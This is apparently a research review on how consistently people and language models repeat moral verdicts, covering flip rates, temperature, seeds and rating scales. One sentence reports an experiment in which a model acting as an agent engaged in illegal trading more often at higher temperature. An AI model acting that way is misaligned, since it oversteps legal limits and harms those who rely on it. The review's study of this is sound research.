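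Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong compare their result for people with an earlier study by Helzer and colleagues, but the two studies calculated consistency differently. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong calculated a correlation for each dilemma and then averaged the correlations. Helzer and colleagues averaged each participant's answers first and then correlated the averages. Equal figures from the two methods would not mean equally stable verdicts, because averages can be more stable than individual answers. *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* (2026) found a large gap of this kind in models.

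For a single rating item, *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) recommends looking at how often a model gives each response and which response is most common. Those counts are enough to calculate a flip rate, which means the same for a model as for a person.

### How the number of categories changes the figures

Even flip rates are comparable only when the questions offer the same answer categories. Someone who answers at random will repeat their answer half the time on a yes-or-no question, but one time in seven on a seven-point scale. An exact match rate of 50% is therefore no better than chance on a yes-or-no question, but far better than chance on a seven-point scale.

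Exact match and modal share can both rank a model as less consistent even though its advice never changes. Suppose one model rates the footbridge 5 in 40% of runs, 6 in 40% and 7 in 20%, while another rates it 3 half the time and 5 the other half. Two ratings from the first model differ 64% of the time, against 50% for the second, and the first model's modal share is lower, at 40% against 50%. But the first model's ratings all mean that you should not push the man, while the second model's verdict changes sides in half of all pairs.

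Recording only which side each rating falls on solves that problem, but leaves the question of how to count the midpoint. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong call any change of rating a shift. They count reversals separately from moves onto the midpoint (rejections) and moves off it (adoptions). If 12 of 100 people reverse, 5 move onto the midpoint and 6 move off it, then 12% have switched sides, but 23% have changed their answer among "should", "should not" and "neither". The 12% is probably too low to compare with a model that may answer only "Yes" or "No", since some of the 11 people who chose the midpoint once would have switched sides if they had been forced to choose.

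Merging verdict categories can lower the flip rate but never raise it. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva use five verdicts, including one that blames only the narrator and one that blames everyone involved. A change between those two counts as a flip when all five verdicts are kept separate, but not when they are merged by whether the narrator is to blame. The merged version is closer to a "should" or "should not" verdict.

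## How often do people change their answer to the same dilemma?

Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong found that, on average across six sacrificial dilemmas, about one person in seven took the opposite side when asked again a week later. The rate depends heavily on the question. In studies where people choose which patient gets a kidney, they almost never change their answer in easy cases but change it nearly one time in five when the choice is close.

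### Verdicts a week apart

Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong recruited 461 people, more than 90% of them British, through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each session included an extra scenario that read like a dilemma but ended by telling participants which answer to select. The researchers excluded anyone who missed the instruction, because careless clicking would add changes unrelated to moral opinion. After these exclusions and the loss of people who did not come back, 288 participants remained.

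*On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time* (Rehren, 2020), a master's thesis on the same experiment, prints the dilemmas in full. Each asks whether someone should cause one death so that five people live. In "Shark", a man on a pier can make a noise that lures a shark away from five swimmers and towards one. In "Gas", a switch diverts poisonous gas from a room with five workers to a room with one. In "Transplant", a surgeon can kill a healthy patient whose organs would save five others. In "Expedition", a hostage can save himself and four others by cutting a fellow hostage's throat. In "Baby", a woman hiding in a cellar can smother her crying baby to keep soldiers from finding and killing everyone there.

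| Dilemma | Correlation, sessions 1 and 2 | Any change of rating, sessions 1 and 2 | Reversals, sessions 1 and 2 | Reversals, sessions 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shark | 0.62 | 55% | 16% | 17% |
| Gas | 0.55 | 56% | 20% | 16% |
| Footbridge | 0.72 | 48% | 10% | 7% |
| Transplant | 0.61 | 30% | 8% | 6% |
| Expedition | 0.66 | 55% | 16% | 15% |
| Baby | 0.74 | 51% | 12% | 10% |
| Average | 0.66 | 49% | 14% | 12% |

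About half of the ratings changed within a week, by nearly two points on average. In 14% of cases the rating crossed the midpoint, in 11% it moved to or from the midpoint, and in 24% only the strength of the verdict changed.

Most people who changed sides didn't just move around the middle of the scale. The average reversal covered 3.6 of the 6 points between the ends of the scale, and on Transplant it covered 4.6. But a reversal can be as small as a step from 3 to 5, and Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong concede that people who rate a dilemma one point from the middle may really be undecided.

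On a yes-or-no question, the 11% who used the midpoint once would have had to take a side. If they had picked at random, half of them would have changed sides, which would bring the flip rate to about 19%. People who chose the midpoint both times would add a little more.

A third session, again about a week later, had 241 usable participants. Between the second and third sessions, the average correlation was 0.74, and participants reversed 12% of their verdicts. In Rehren's analysis, the same 241 people had a correlation of 0.67 and a reversal rate of 14% between the first two sessions, so the improvement wasn't due to less consistent people dropping out. Participants may have started to remember the dilemmas despite the changed names, or their opinions may have firmed up.

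### Reasons or noise?

Someone who changes a verdict for a good reason should stick to the new one, so the third session can help show whether changes are reasoned or random. Suppose that a rating is a settled opinion plus random error. If someone's rating rises by two points between the first and second sessions, then on average the first rating was one point below their opinion and the second was one point above it. The third rating should therefore fall by one point on average, whereas it should not fall if the rise reflected a new opinion.

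In Rehren's data, ratings moved back by 0.39 points for every point of the earlier change. That figure would be 0.5 if all the changes were noise and 0 if they were all lasting changes of opinion. On this simple model, lasting changes account for about a fifth of the variation in how much ratings moved from week to week, and random error accounts for the rest.

Reversals followed a similar pattern. Rehren found that the odds of a reversal between the second and third sessions were 7.6 times as high if the same person had already reversed on that dilemma between the first two. The odds are the probability that a reversal happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. Given the overall reversal rates, this implies that people reversed again in roughly 40% of the cases where they had reversed before, and reversed for the first time in about 8% of the others. If people had reversed the first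 time after careful thought, few would have reversed again so soon. The published article gives smaller odds ratios, 4.9 for what it calls revisions and 3.1 for any change of rating, but reaches the same conclusion.

When Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong asked participants directly, nearly half (46.5%) said they had thought about the scenarios or discussed them with someone between sessions, but only 16% said they had changed their mind as a result. Those who reported changing their mind accounted for between 16% and 19% of all the rating changes, close to the one-fifth estimate above.

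If people were changing their verdicts after reflection, more reflective people should have changed theirs more often. Participants completed a questionnaire on open-mindedness, another on how much they enjoy thinking, and a set of maths problems whose obvious answers are wrong. None of the three measures predicted how often ratings changed. Enjoyment of thinking predicted slightly more revisions, and success on the maths problems predicted slightly fewer.

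People also don't seem to have become surer of their views with practice, since only 45% of the ratings that stayed on the same side of the scale moved towards that end.

These tests make it unlikely that most changes came from reflection, but they are indirect. People are often wrong about why they changed their minds, and the short questionnaire on enjoyment of thinking had poor internal consistency. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong suggest giving people arguments against their verdicts between sessions, which would be a stronger test. They did not test whether participants' circumstances affected their answers. Someone might answer differently when tired, drunk or near a bad smell, though the evidence for each effect is mixed. Such changes would count as noise in this study, even though they had causes.

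### A small chance for everyone, or a coin toss for some?

A reversal rate of 14% could arise in two very different ways. Everyone might have the same 92% chance of giving their usual verdict each time they are asked (p ≈ 0.92 solves 2p(1 − p) = 0.14). Alternatively, 72% of people might always give the same verdict, while the other 28% have no view and answer at random, so that half of them reverse.

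Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong counted how many of the six dilemmas each person reversed on. The table compares their counts with the predictions of each description. The equal-risk column uses each dilemma's reversal rate.

| Dilemmas reversed | Observed | Equal risk for everyone | Same 28% always toss a coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46% | 41% | 72% |
| One | 33% | 40% | 3% |
| Two | 16% | 16% | 7% |
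| Three or more | 5% | 4% | 18% |

The people who answer at random can't be the same ones on every dilemma, because over half of the participants reversed at least once and few did so often. But they could be different people on different dilemmas. If each person had a settled answer to four or five dilemmas and was undecided on the other one or two, the counts would look much like those in the equal-risk column.

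The third session cannot decide between these descriptions, because both predict the same result. If the people who reverse are tossing a coin, they have a 50% chance of reversing again. If everyone has a 92% chance of giving their usual verdict each time, a person who has just reversed is equally likely to have gone from their usual verdict to the unusual one or the other way round. They will reverse again 92% of the time in the first case and 8% of the time in the second, which averages 50%. Under either description, someone who did not reverse the first time has about an 8% chance of doing so the next time.

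Both therefore imply an odds ratio of about 11. Rehren's odds ratio of 7.6 has a 95% confidence interval of 4.9 to 11.9, so it is compatible with either. The odds ratios suggest that most reversals were noise, but they don't show how the noise is distributed among people. Rehren's figure may be below 11 because a few people changed their minds for good, or because some people reversed once and then moved to the midpoint, which does not count as a reversal.

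Telling the two descriptions apart takes more answers per person. Boerstler and colleagues asked people to choose between pairs of kidney patients in up to ten sessions over two weeks. In their second study, they analysed 52 participants and showed six of the pairs twice in every session, so someone who attended all ten sessions judged each of those pairs 20 times. On three pairs chosen to divide opinion, participants gave their usual answer 86% to 88% of the time on average.

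Between 27% and 42% of participants, depending on the pair, gave the same answer every time. If everyone had the same 0.86 chance (p) of giving their usual answer, only 5% would do so 20 times running, and 22% would do so ten times running, which is roughly the fewest answers any participant gave. Three or four people per pair were less than 60% stable, which is hardly better than a coin toss. So on a given hard question, some people have a settled answer and others have almost none. Only five of the 52 participants were perfectly consistent on all six pairs.

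### Close calls and easy ones

In the kidney studies, people repeated their own answers most often on the pairs where they agreed with one another. The last column of the table gives the range of flip rates possible at each average stability, based on the bounds from the previous section.

| Boerstler and colleagues' pairs | How participants' answers split | Average stability | Possible flip rate |
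|---|---|---|---|
| Study Two, three easy pairs | 99 to 1 or more lopsided | 99.0–99.6% | Up to 2% |
| Study One, two pairs | 92 to 8 | 93.9–95.3% | 5–12% |
| Study One, one pair | 59 to 41 | 89.7% | 10–18% |
| Study Two, one pair | 72 to 28 | 87.9% | 12–21% |
| Study Two, one pair | 63 to 37 | 85.8% | 14–24% |
| Study Two, one pair | 53 to 47 | 86.4% | 14–24% |

Boerstler and colleagues also counted how many people fell into each band of stability. If each person is assigned the middle of their band, the flip rate for the three contested pairs in Study Two is roughly 15% to 20%, close to the figure for Gas and Shark.

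In the most evenly split pair, one patient would gain ten more years of life from the transplant and could work twice as many hours a week afterwards. The other had waited two years longer and had an elderly dependant. Participants had no obvious way to weigh these considerations against each other.

Slips of the finger are unlikely to explain the changes, because in Study Two a window asked participants to confirm each choice, and they went back to change fewer than 2% of them. Haste doesn't explain the changes either, because on the contested pairs people took longer over answers that differed from their usual choice than over answers that matched it. For the most evenly split pair, they took an average of 13.7 seconds when their answer differed and 9.1 seconds when it matched.

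Participants were less stable when the two patients' scores, calculated with the participant's own feature weights, were closer together. Across the contested pairs, the correlation between this gap and stability was 0.43. Having too much information to compare does not explain the instability, because participants were 99% stable on an easy pair whose patients differed on all five features, as the patients in every contested pair did.

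This suggests some of the instability is not a failure of judgment. A person who thinks two patients have equally strong claims can pick either one without changing their principles. Boerstler and colleagues accept this, but point out that the choice still matters a great deal to the patients.

Keswani and colleagues repeated the experiment on a larger scale. Of the 1,410 participants, they analysed 404 who gave valid answers in at least three of five sessions. The sessions were about 45 hours apart on average, and participants saw six pairs of patients twice in each one. In the two easiest pairs, seven of the eight features favoured one patient and one favoured the other. In the two hardest, four features favoured each patient.

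Participants departed from their usual choice in 6% to 20% of answers, depending on the pair. The same conversion gives a flip rate of 6% to 11% for the steadiest pair and 20% to 32% for the least steady. Most participants answered each pair only six to ten times, which makes them look slightly steadier than they were. People who considered more features were less steady, and so, to a lesser extent, were people who took longer to decide.

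Both research teams showed each repeated pair twice within a session, so they could compare answers given minutes apart with answers given days apart, but neither paper reports this comparison. If people changed their answers equally often in both cases, gradual changes in opinion could not explain much of the inconsistency.

Keswani and colleagues fitted a separate model to each person's choices in each session, and these models give weak, indirect evidence of drift. The correlation between the models' agreement and the time between sessions was only −0.12, so the gap accounts for little more than 1% of the variation in agreement. Fifty-five participants often changed their answers even though their models stayed fairly similar, as one would expect of people with fixed priorities who find the choices close. Another 153 were unstable on both measures. Their priorities may have shifted, or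 they may have answered more or less at random, and we can't tell which from their choices alone.

Boerstler and colleagues made a similar comparison in Study Two. Two models trained on separate sessions from the same person agreed on about 80% of all possible patient pairs, while models of two different people agreed on 73%. This small gap understates the difference, because the models of different people were trained on all of each person's sessions, whereas each model in the same-person comparison was trained on only one session of 60 choices. The researchers also simulated participants who followed a fixed rule perfectly, and models trained on separate sessions from the same simulated participant agreed only 89% of the time. Real people therefore scored about nine points lower than perfectly consistent people would have on the same test.

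### Longer gaps and other moral questions

Sacrificial dilemmas set one moral consideration against another, so verdicts on them could be unusually unstable. Rehren compared these dilemmas with the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, which asks people how strongly they agree with short statements about harm, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. One is that it is wrong for rich children to inherit a lot of money while poor children inherit nothing.

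Rehren reanalysed public data from 127 people who completed this questionnaire three times, with about two and a half years between the first two occasions and about a year between the second and third. Between 13% and 20% of answers reversed over the longer gap, and 10% to 15% over the shorter one, depending on which of the five topics the statements concerned.

These rates are close to the 14% and 12% for dilemmas a week apart. If opinions drifted steadily, people should have reversed far more often in two and a half years than in a week, whereas reversals from random error don't increase with the gap between answers. The comparison can't exclude some drift, though, because different people answered different questions on different scales. Ratings on the questionnaire moved back by 0.32 points for each point of earlier change, less than the 0.39 for dilemmas, as we would expect if a larger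 share of the changes over those years were lasting.

Correlations from other studies also suggest that dilemmas are not unusual in how consistently people answer them. Two studies that repeated the questionnaire after about a month found correlations between 0.46 and 0.82 for the five topics. Another questionnaire, based on the theory that morality consists of solutions to problems of cooperation, had correlations between 0.66 and 0.87 over a month. An interview that measures how people reason about moral problems had a correlation of only 0.44. The average of 0.66 for dilemmas is well within this range. Psychologists often treat 0.70 as an adequate retest correlation, but Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong note that this is only a convention and doesn't help a philosopher decide whether to trust a verdict.

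Luttrell and Togans (2021) analysed five longitudinal studies of attitudes towards 19 topics and found that people's attitudes changed less when they said those attitudes were based on morality. This held after accounting for people's certainty and how important they considered the topic, although the strength of the effect varied between topics. People could still often change their answers to dilemmas, because someone deeply committed to both saving lives and not killing may be unsure which should win when the two conflict.

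All these studies tested members of the public, usually on hypothetical cases. Professional philosophers may not be more consistent, since Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong cite research in which the same morally irrelevant influences affected both philosophers and lay people.

### Why averages repeat better than single verdicts

Helzer and colleagues were much more optimistic in *Once a Utilitarian, Consistently a Utilitarian?* (2017). They asked 122 adults whether the action in each of five sacrificial dilemmas was appropriate, yes or no, and asked again at least eight days later. The correlation between people's average answers on the two occasions was 0.66. In two further studies, with 130 and 327 participants, each person made 32 moral judgments across eight contexts known to influence them. People largely kept their position relative to one another, and the researchers describe the consistency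 of their combined judgments as near-perfect.

Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong consider their 0.66 a replication of the first result, although their figure is for single dilemmas and the first was for averages of five. Averages are usually more consistent when people are asked again, because chance changes tend to cancel out while a person's general leaning remains.

Averaging raises the correlation more when the dilemmas have more in common. If Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong's six dilemmas all measured a single disposition equally well, averaging them would raise the correlation from 0.66 for one dilemma to 0.92, by the Spearman–Brown formula. If the dilemmas had nothing in common, it would stay at 0.66. Reversing the calculation suggests that the correlation for a single dilemma in the study by Helzer and colleagues was between 0.28 and 0.66. Their participants may therefore have been less consistent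 on each dilemma than the matching figures imply, perhaps partly because a yes-or-no answer does not show how strongly someone holds a view.

People can also change individual verdicts while their average across 32 judgments stays almost perfectly consistent. If any two judgments by the same person correlate at only 0.3, the formula gives a reliability of 0.93 for an average of 32. With enough dilemmas, a psychologist can therefore reliably rank people from most to least utilitarian, even if those people reverse some of their answers every time. But some researchers use only one dilemma, and Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong estimate that about one in seven participants would then get opposite results from one week to the next.

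## How often do models change their verdict when nothing has changed?

When researchers send a model exactly the same moral question twice at the same settings, the two verdicts differ in roughly 1% to 14% of cases, depending on the model and the questions. Ratings on a scale of five or more points change more often, but a model can change its rating without changing sides.

In an early study, *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment* (2023), Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl repeatedly asked ChatGPT whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five. It sometimes argued for the sacrifice and sometimes against it. They mainly studied whether such advice sways people, so the paper shows that reversals happen but does not measure how common they are.

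In *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs* (2023), Scherrer, Shi and colleagues used repeated answers from 28 models to estimate how likely each model was to choose each action. Most models chose the commonsense action in low-ambiguity scenarios, where one action is clearly preferable, and most were uncertain in high-ambiguity scenarios. But the estimates pooled several wordings of each question, and some models were uncertain only because the wording affected their answers. Later studies repeat the exact prompt, which removes wording as an explanation.

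### Everyday conflicts, asked three times

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva collected 2,939 posts from r/AmItheAsshole, a forum where people describe a conflict, often with a partner or relative, and ask whether they were in the wrong. The posts date from January to March 2025, recent enough that the models were less likely to have seen them in training. Each prompt asked for one of five verdicts: the narrator is at fault, the other party is, everyone is, no one is, or there is too little information to say. The model had to give its verdict before explaining it, so random variation in the explanation could not change the verdict.

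Four models judged every conflict three times at a temperature of 0.4. The table's flip rates use the two-thirds rule. All three answers differed on only 40 conflicts, so accounting for them would raise a model's flip rate by at most half a percentage point.

| Model | Not unanimous over three runs | Flip rate | Mean normalized entropy, 15 draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.9% | 2.6% | 0.043 |
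| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 6.2% | 4.1% | 0.055 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 9.8% | 6.5% | 0.093 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 13.4% | 8.9% | 0.157 |

GPT-4.1 changes its verdict in about one in 38 pairs of answers to the same question, and DeepSeek V3 in about one in 11. Different models disagree with each other far more often. They gave the same verdict on 63% to 77% of the conflicts, depending on which two we compare.

The entropies come from a separate check, in which each model answered 200 randomly chosen conflicts 15 times. They rank the models in the same order but suggest higher flip rates. The smallest possible split in 15 answers, 14 to 1, has an entropy of 0.15 on the five-verdict scale, and 13% of the pairs of answers differ (14 of 105). DeepSeek V3's average entropy was 0.157, slightly higher than if it had given one stray verdict on every conflict. Its flip rate on those 200 conflicts must therefore have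 been at least about 13%, compared with 9% over the full set. For GPT-4.1, the same reasoning gives at least 3.5%, compared with 2.6%. The 200 conflicts may have included a larger share of hard cases than the full set, but chance is unlikely to explain all of DeepSeek V3's gap, so its flip rate may be well above 9%.

Two features of the study keep all these rates low. First, 56% of the verdicts blamed only the other party, which suggests that many of the conflicts were easy to judge. Second, the temperature was low. At temperature 1, the example model from earlier outputs "No" on the footbridge case 70% of the time. At 0.4, it would do so 89% of the time, and its flip rate would fall from 42% to 19%.

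### Telling noise from a real effect

A model's flip rate on unchanged prompts gives researchers a baseline for judging whether a change to the prompt affects the verdict. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva had another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, make small edits to each story, such as removing a sentence, changing the weather or adding an irrelevant detail. The verdict changed on 7.5% of the edited stories. Since the models gave inconsistent verdicts on an average of 8.3% of unedited stories, the researchers concluded that the effect of the edits was largely within the models' normal variation.

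As we saw earlier, those two percentages aren't directly comparable. For a question with two possible verdicts, a new answer to an unchanged story differs from the majority of three earlier answers between one third and two thirds as often as three answers fail to agree. The proportion is near one third if the model is almost settled on every story, and two thirds if it is evenly torn on the stories where it varies at all. This gives an approximate range for how many changes we should expect from noise alone:

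| Model | Verdict changed after a small edit | Expected from noise alone |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 7.3% | 1.3–2.6% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 7.1% | 2.1–4.1% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 7.6% | 3.3–6.5% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 8.2% | 4.5–8.9% |

Small edits changed GPT-4.1's verdicts nearly three times as often as noise could, even at the top of the noise range. Only for DeepSeek V3 could noise explain all the changes. Averaging across models hid this difference because the two noisiest models raised the average noise level, while the edits affected all four models about equally. A simpler way to measure noise would be to send the original story a fourth time and compare that answer with the majority of the first three, as for the edited story.

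The choice of baseline matters less for larger effects. When Gemini retold the stories in the third person or in a more neutral first person, 24% of verdicts changed, far above the noise for every model.

### The same prompt, weeks later

Three runs in quick succession can't show whether a model's verdicts hold up over time. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) provides something closer to a human retest, almost as a by-product. The study gave ten models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google 20 dilemmas on subjects such as sacrificing some people to save others, redistributing money and assisted dying. Each question was a new request at temperature 1, with nothing from earlier questions in the model's context.

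Huang ran two versions of the test that worded the opposite of a question differently. Some prompts, including many that asked the model to pick option A or B, were identical in both versions. Three models therefore received the same prompts twice, days or weeks apart.

| Model and setting | Time between answers | Pairs compared | Agreement | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5, thinking off | Four weeks | 2,981 | 97.5% | 2.5% |
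| Claude Sonnet 4.5, thinking off | Two weeks | 5,440 | 98.8% | 1.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, reasoning effort "none" | 3 to 14 days | 5,251 | 85.6% | 14.4% |

With these settings, the models answered without writing out any reasoning, so the figures may not apply to the same models when they reason first.

GPT-5.6 Luna, the newest of the three models, changed its answer about one time in seven, far more often than the two Claude models. The temperature was higher than van Nuenen and Sachdeva used, but it was the same for all three models.

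The length of the gap made no clear difference. Luna's answers agreed 82.5% of the time over about 3 days and 85.7% over about 14 days. If its behaviour had been drifting, agreement should have been lower over the longer gap. The 3-day figure comes from only 126 pairs, though, so it could be off by about seven percentage points in either direction.

Luna's changes also cancelled out. Huang measured how far each model's choices favoured the greater good over a moral rule, on a scale from −1 to +1. Although 755 of Luna's answers changed between the two rounds, its average moved by less than 0.001, with a margin of error of about 0.025. Answers drawn at random from stable probabilities would produce this pattern. Luna would look almost perfectly consistent to a researcher who checked only the average.

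These agreement rates may be somewhat too high because they exclude the 19% to 26% of pairs, depending on the model, in which Huang's software could not read one or both answers as a choice. If a model gives more unreadable answers on the dilemmas where its verdict varies most, the remaining pairs will overstate its consistency. Huang found signs of this in another configuration, Claude Sonnet 4.6 at maximum reasoning effort, which gave readable answers more often on dilemmas where it leaned strongly to one side.

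### Repeating an answer without a settled view

Sonnet 4.5 had the highest agreement of the three, but this doesn't show that it had the most settled moral views. Huang also asked the models each dilemma's original question and, in a separate request, whether they opposed the proposed action. A respondent with a definite view should say "yes" to one and "no" to the other. Sonnet 4.5 did this in only 17% of cases and said "no" to both in the other 83%. Haiku 4.5 gave opposite answers in 45% of cases and Luna in 60%.

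So the order of the models is reversed, and the one that repeated itself most often also contradicted itself most often. A model with a strong tendency to say "no" gives very repeatable answers whatever the dilemma. Huang found that the models also favoured particular labels and positions on the page, so some of the agreement on the retest's A-or-B questions could have come from these biases. Repeating the identical prompt cannot detect biases of either kind, because they affect both answers in the same way.

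Models do repeat some answers almost perfectly because the task is easy. In another part of the study, models stated their decisions in their own words, and two other models classified which course of action each statement described. Huang had them repeat the classification three times. A Claude Opus model gave the same classification all three times in 99.8% of cases, and a GPT model did so in 99.3%. Reading a stated decision is usually much easier than making one, so there was less room for the answer to vary.

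### When the model changes but its name does not

Of the ten models Huang tested, only Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a dated version name, which reduces the risk of an unannounced change to the model. The others had names such as "claude-sonnet-4-6", which don't show whether the model has changed.

Sonnet 4.6 behaved differently in data collected seven weeks apart. The measured effect of option order on its answers shifted by 0.09, and the model began refusing two vet dilemmas it had previously answered. Discarding refusals would hide the new refusals, and counting them as a separate verdict would record the change as inconsistency, even though sampling noise did not cause it.

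Reasoning settings affected refusals as well as the date. Sonnet 4.6 refused none of the 480 requests to rate these two dilemmas when it had a fixed reasoning budget, but it refused 471 to 479 of them during the same period when reasoning was off or at low effort. A researcher repeating a prompt therefore has to match the reasoning settings as well as the model name and temperature.

Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Luna could also have changed between the test and the retest. For the two Claude models, such a change can't have had much effect, because noise and any change in the model together altered at most 2.5% of the readable answers. Luna changed its answers more often, so a change in the model could have had a larger effect, but its average barely moved, which suggests that most of the disagreements between its two sets of answers were noise.

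### Ratings repeat less often than choices

A model has more ways to differ from its earlier answer when it has to choose a number. Huang asked models to rate how acceptable, right or advisable an action was, on scales from 0 to 10 and from 0 to 100, and repeated each prompt four or five times at temperature 1. All the ratings were identical in 40% of cases, with a range of 9.5% to 78.5% depending on the model and its reasoning setting.

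At least 24% of all pairs of ratings differ, because each of the other cases has at least one odd rating among its five, which makes at least 4 of the 10 pairs disagree. That is well above Luna's 14% for choices, but it includes changes as small as a move from 70 to 71 on the longer scale.

Rewording the question still affected the ratings much more than repeating it. In the typical configuration, differences between repeats accounted for only about a tenth of the variation across equivalent versions of a question. That share was highest for Luna with low reasoning effort, at 28%.

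*The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce, 2026) tested a wider range of models on shorter scales. Its scenarios describe two patients who need the same kidney, one of whom has a habit, such as smoking or heavy drinking, that may have damaged their kidneys. The models rated how responsible this patient was for the habit, the illness and not getting the kidney. The study covered 12 models, seven of them both with and without extended reasoning, for a total of 19 configurations. Each configuration answered every version of the scenario in ten separate sessions at temperature 1.

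The researchers reported the modal share for each question, averaged over the versions of the scenario. The median configuration gave its most common rating in these proportions of its answers:

| Question | Scale | Median modal share |
|---|---|---|
| Is the patient responsible for the habit? | Five points | 84% |
| Is the patient responsible for not getting the kidney? | Five points | 68% |
| Is it the patient's own fault if the kidney goes to the other patient because of the habit? | Seven points | 73% |
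| Was the patient responsible for the habit? | Seven points | 63% |

The questions about the habit had both the highest and the lowest share. The longer, seven-point scale probably explains part of the difference, but the scenarios that used it also varied whether the patient had known about the health risks.

A modal share of 84% over ten answers means two ratings differ 18% to 32% of the time, depending on how the other answers are distributed. With a share of 63% on the seven-point scale, they differ 41% to 64% of the time. These rates are much higher than the flip rates for choices, but they count any change of rating, even from "agree" to "strongly agree".

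Hosseini and colleagues compare the shares with chance levels of 20% on the five-point scale and 14% on the seven-point scale. These levels are too low, because if a model picked its ratings at random, its most common rating would on average account for about 38% of ten answers on the five-point scale and 32% on the seven-point scale. The models are still far more consistent than that, but by a smaller margin than these chance levels suggest.

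The sessions were also not exact repeats of a single prompt. To imitate a human participant, each session took the model through all the versions of a scenario in one conversation, so later prompts included its earlier answers. An early difference between two sessions could therefore lead to later differences. When the researchers instead asked every question on its own, average ratings shifted by about half a point, and the share of answers that allocated the kidney at random fell from 83% to 64%. Earlier answers clearly influenced later ones, so the modal shares reflect more than independent draws from the same probabilities.

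A single model's consistency can depend heavily on the question. When asked who should receive treatment, Claude Haiku 4.5 with thinking off chose to decide at random in every trial about kidneys or a lung cancer drug. In trials about hip replacements, where smoking makes recovery from surgery harder but did not cause the illness, it gave the treatment to the non-smoker 85% of the time. Some of the remaining 15% may reflect differences between versions of the scenario, since the researchers varied what the patients knew about the risks.

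## How do temperature and random seed change moral verdicts?

The repeat studies described so far each used a single temperature, 0.4 in one case and 1 in the others. In studies that vary the temperature, verdicts usually become less repeatable as it rises, though often not by much. When four older models chose between two options, their answers at temperature 1 matched their answers at 0 in 79% to 97% of scenarios. The largest change comes from an experiment in which models act instead of judging, where one model's rate of illegal trading rose from 5% to 53%.

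Changing the seed, by contrast, only produces a new draw, so a seed study counts how often the draws disagree.

### Two options, five temperatures

In *Evaluating Moral Beliefs across LLMs through a Pluralistic Framework*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2024) gave four models 472 scenarios in Chinese, each with two options. In one, a divorced mother considers a sham marriage that would get her seriously ill child free medical care. The models had to give their choice first, then rate how firm it was from 1 to 3, then explain their reason. The researchers collected answers at temperatures of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, and counted how often the choices matched between each pair of temperatures. The models date from 2023, so the results are mainly of historical interest.

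| Model | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGLM2-6B | 81% | 80% | 80% | 79% |
| Ernie-Bot-turbo | 97% | 98% | 97% | 97% |
| Gemini Pro | 100% | 98% | 94% | 92% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 100% | 99% | 95% | 94% |

*Share of choices that match the same model's choice at temperature 0*

The models gave their choice before their reason, so the choice was close to a one-word answer. If temperature 0 gives a model's most probable choice, the last column is the average modal share at temperature 1. GPT-3.5's 94% would then mean a flip rate between 6% and 11%. Liu and colleagues also asked every question three times at temperature 0.9, and GPT-3.5 made the same choice each time in 89% of scenarios, which is a flip rate of 7% by the two-thirds rule. For ChatGLM, the table implies a flip rate of 21% to 33%, and the three rounds give 29%.

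Gemini and GPT-3.5 hardly changed up to temperature 0.5 and changed more after that, as the power formula predicts for a mixture of easy and moderately hard questions. ChatGLM lost about a fifth of its agreement in the first temperature step and almost nothing afterwards. Two explanations would produce the same table. ChatGLM might have been nearly undecided on about 40% of the scenarios and settled on the rest, since an even split stays even at every temperature above 0. Or it might have failed to repeat its own answers at temperature 0.

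Temperature affected the firmness scores more than the choices. GPT-3.5 changed how sure it claimed to be more often than it changed sides, and its firmness scores at temperatures 0 and 1 matched in 68% of scenarios. The lowest score agreement for any model and pair of temperatures was 65%, though the paper's text gives the minimum as 66%.

### Five seeds per request

The most detailed seed study covers refusals rather than moral dilemmas. Larsen (2026), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 harmful requests to four open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, using five seeds at each of four temperatures. Another model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, classified each response as a refusal, partial help or full compliance.

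| Temperature | Gemma 3 12B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.9% | 5.1% | 12.0% | 9.2% |
| 0.3 | 9.9% | 12.7% | 17.6% | 15.4% |
| 0.7 | 11.3% | 17.2% | 18.6% | 20.1% |
| 1 | 12.6% | 23.6% | 18.4% | 22.8% |

*Share of requests on which the five seeds did not all give the same label*

Larsen calls these figures flip rates, but they are higher than the probability that two answers differ, because a request counts if even one of its five labels is different. For Llama, the average share of the five answers with the most common label fell from 98.5% at temperature 0 to 92.6% at temperature 1, so two answers differed about 2% to 3% of the time at 0 and 10% to 15% of the time at 1. Greedy decoding draws no random numbers, so the variation at temperature 0 comes from the computation and from the model that assigned the labels, not from the seed.

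Larsen also measured how often a single answer from Llama matched the majority of all five, this time with labels from Llama 3.1 70B. It matched 98.7% of the time at temperature 0 and 90.3% at temperature 1. Both figures slightly overestimate how often a fresh answer would match, because the single answer was one of the five.

Like a moral verdict, a refusal is one of a few positions a model can take on whether to do something. But developers train models to refuse harmful requests, and most of these requests had an obvious answer, so the same models may well be less stable on dilemmas.

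### Why some verdicts barely move

Whether temperature changes a verdict depends mostly on how close the model is to an even split between answers. The table applies the power formula to four one-word answers.

| Probability of "No" at temperature 1 | Flip rate at 0.25 | Flip rate at 0.5 | Flip rate at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.51 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 0.70 | 6% | 26% | 42% |
| 0.90 | Under 0.1% | 2% | 18% |
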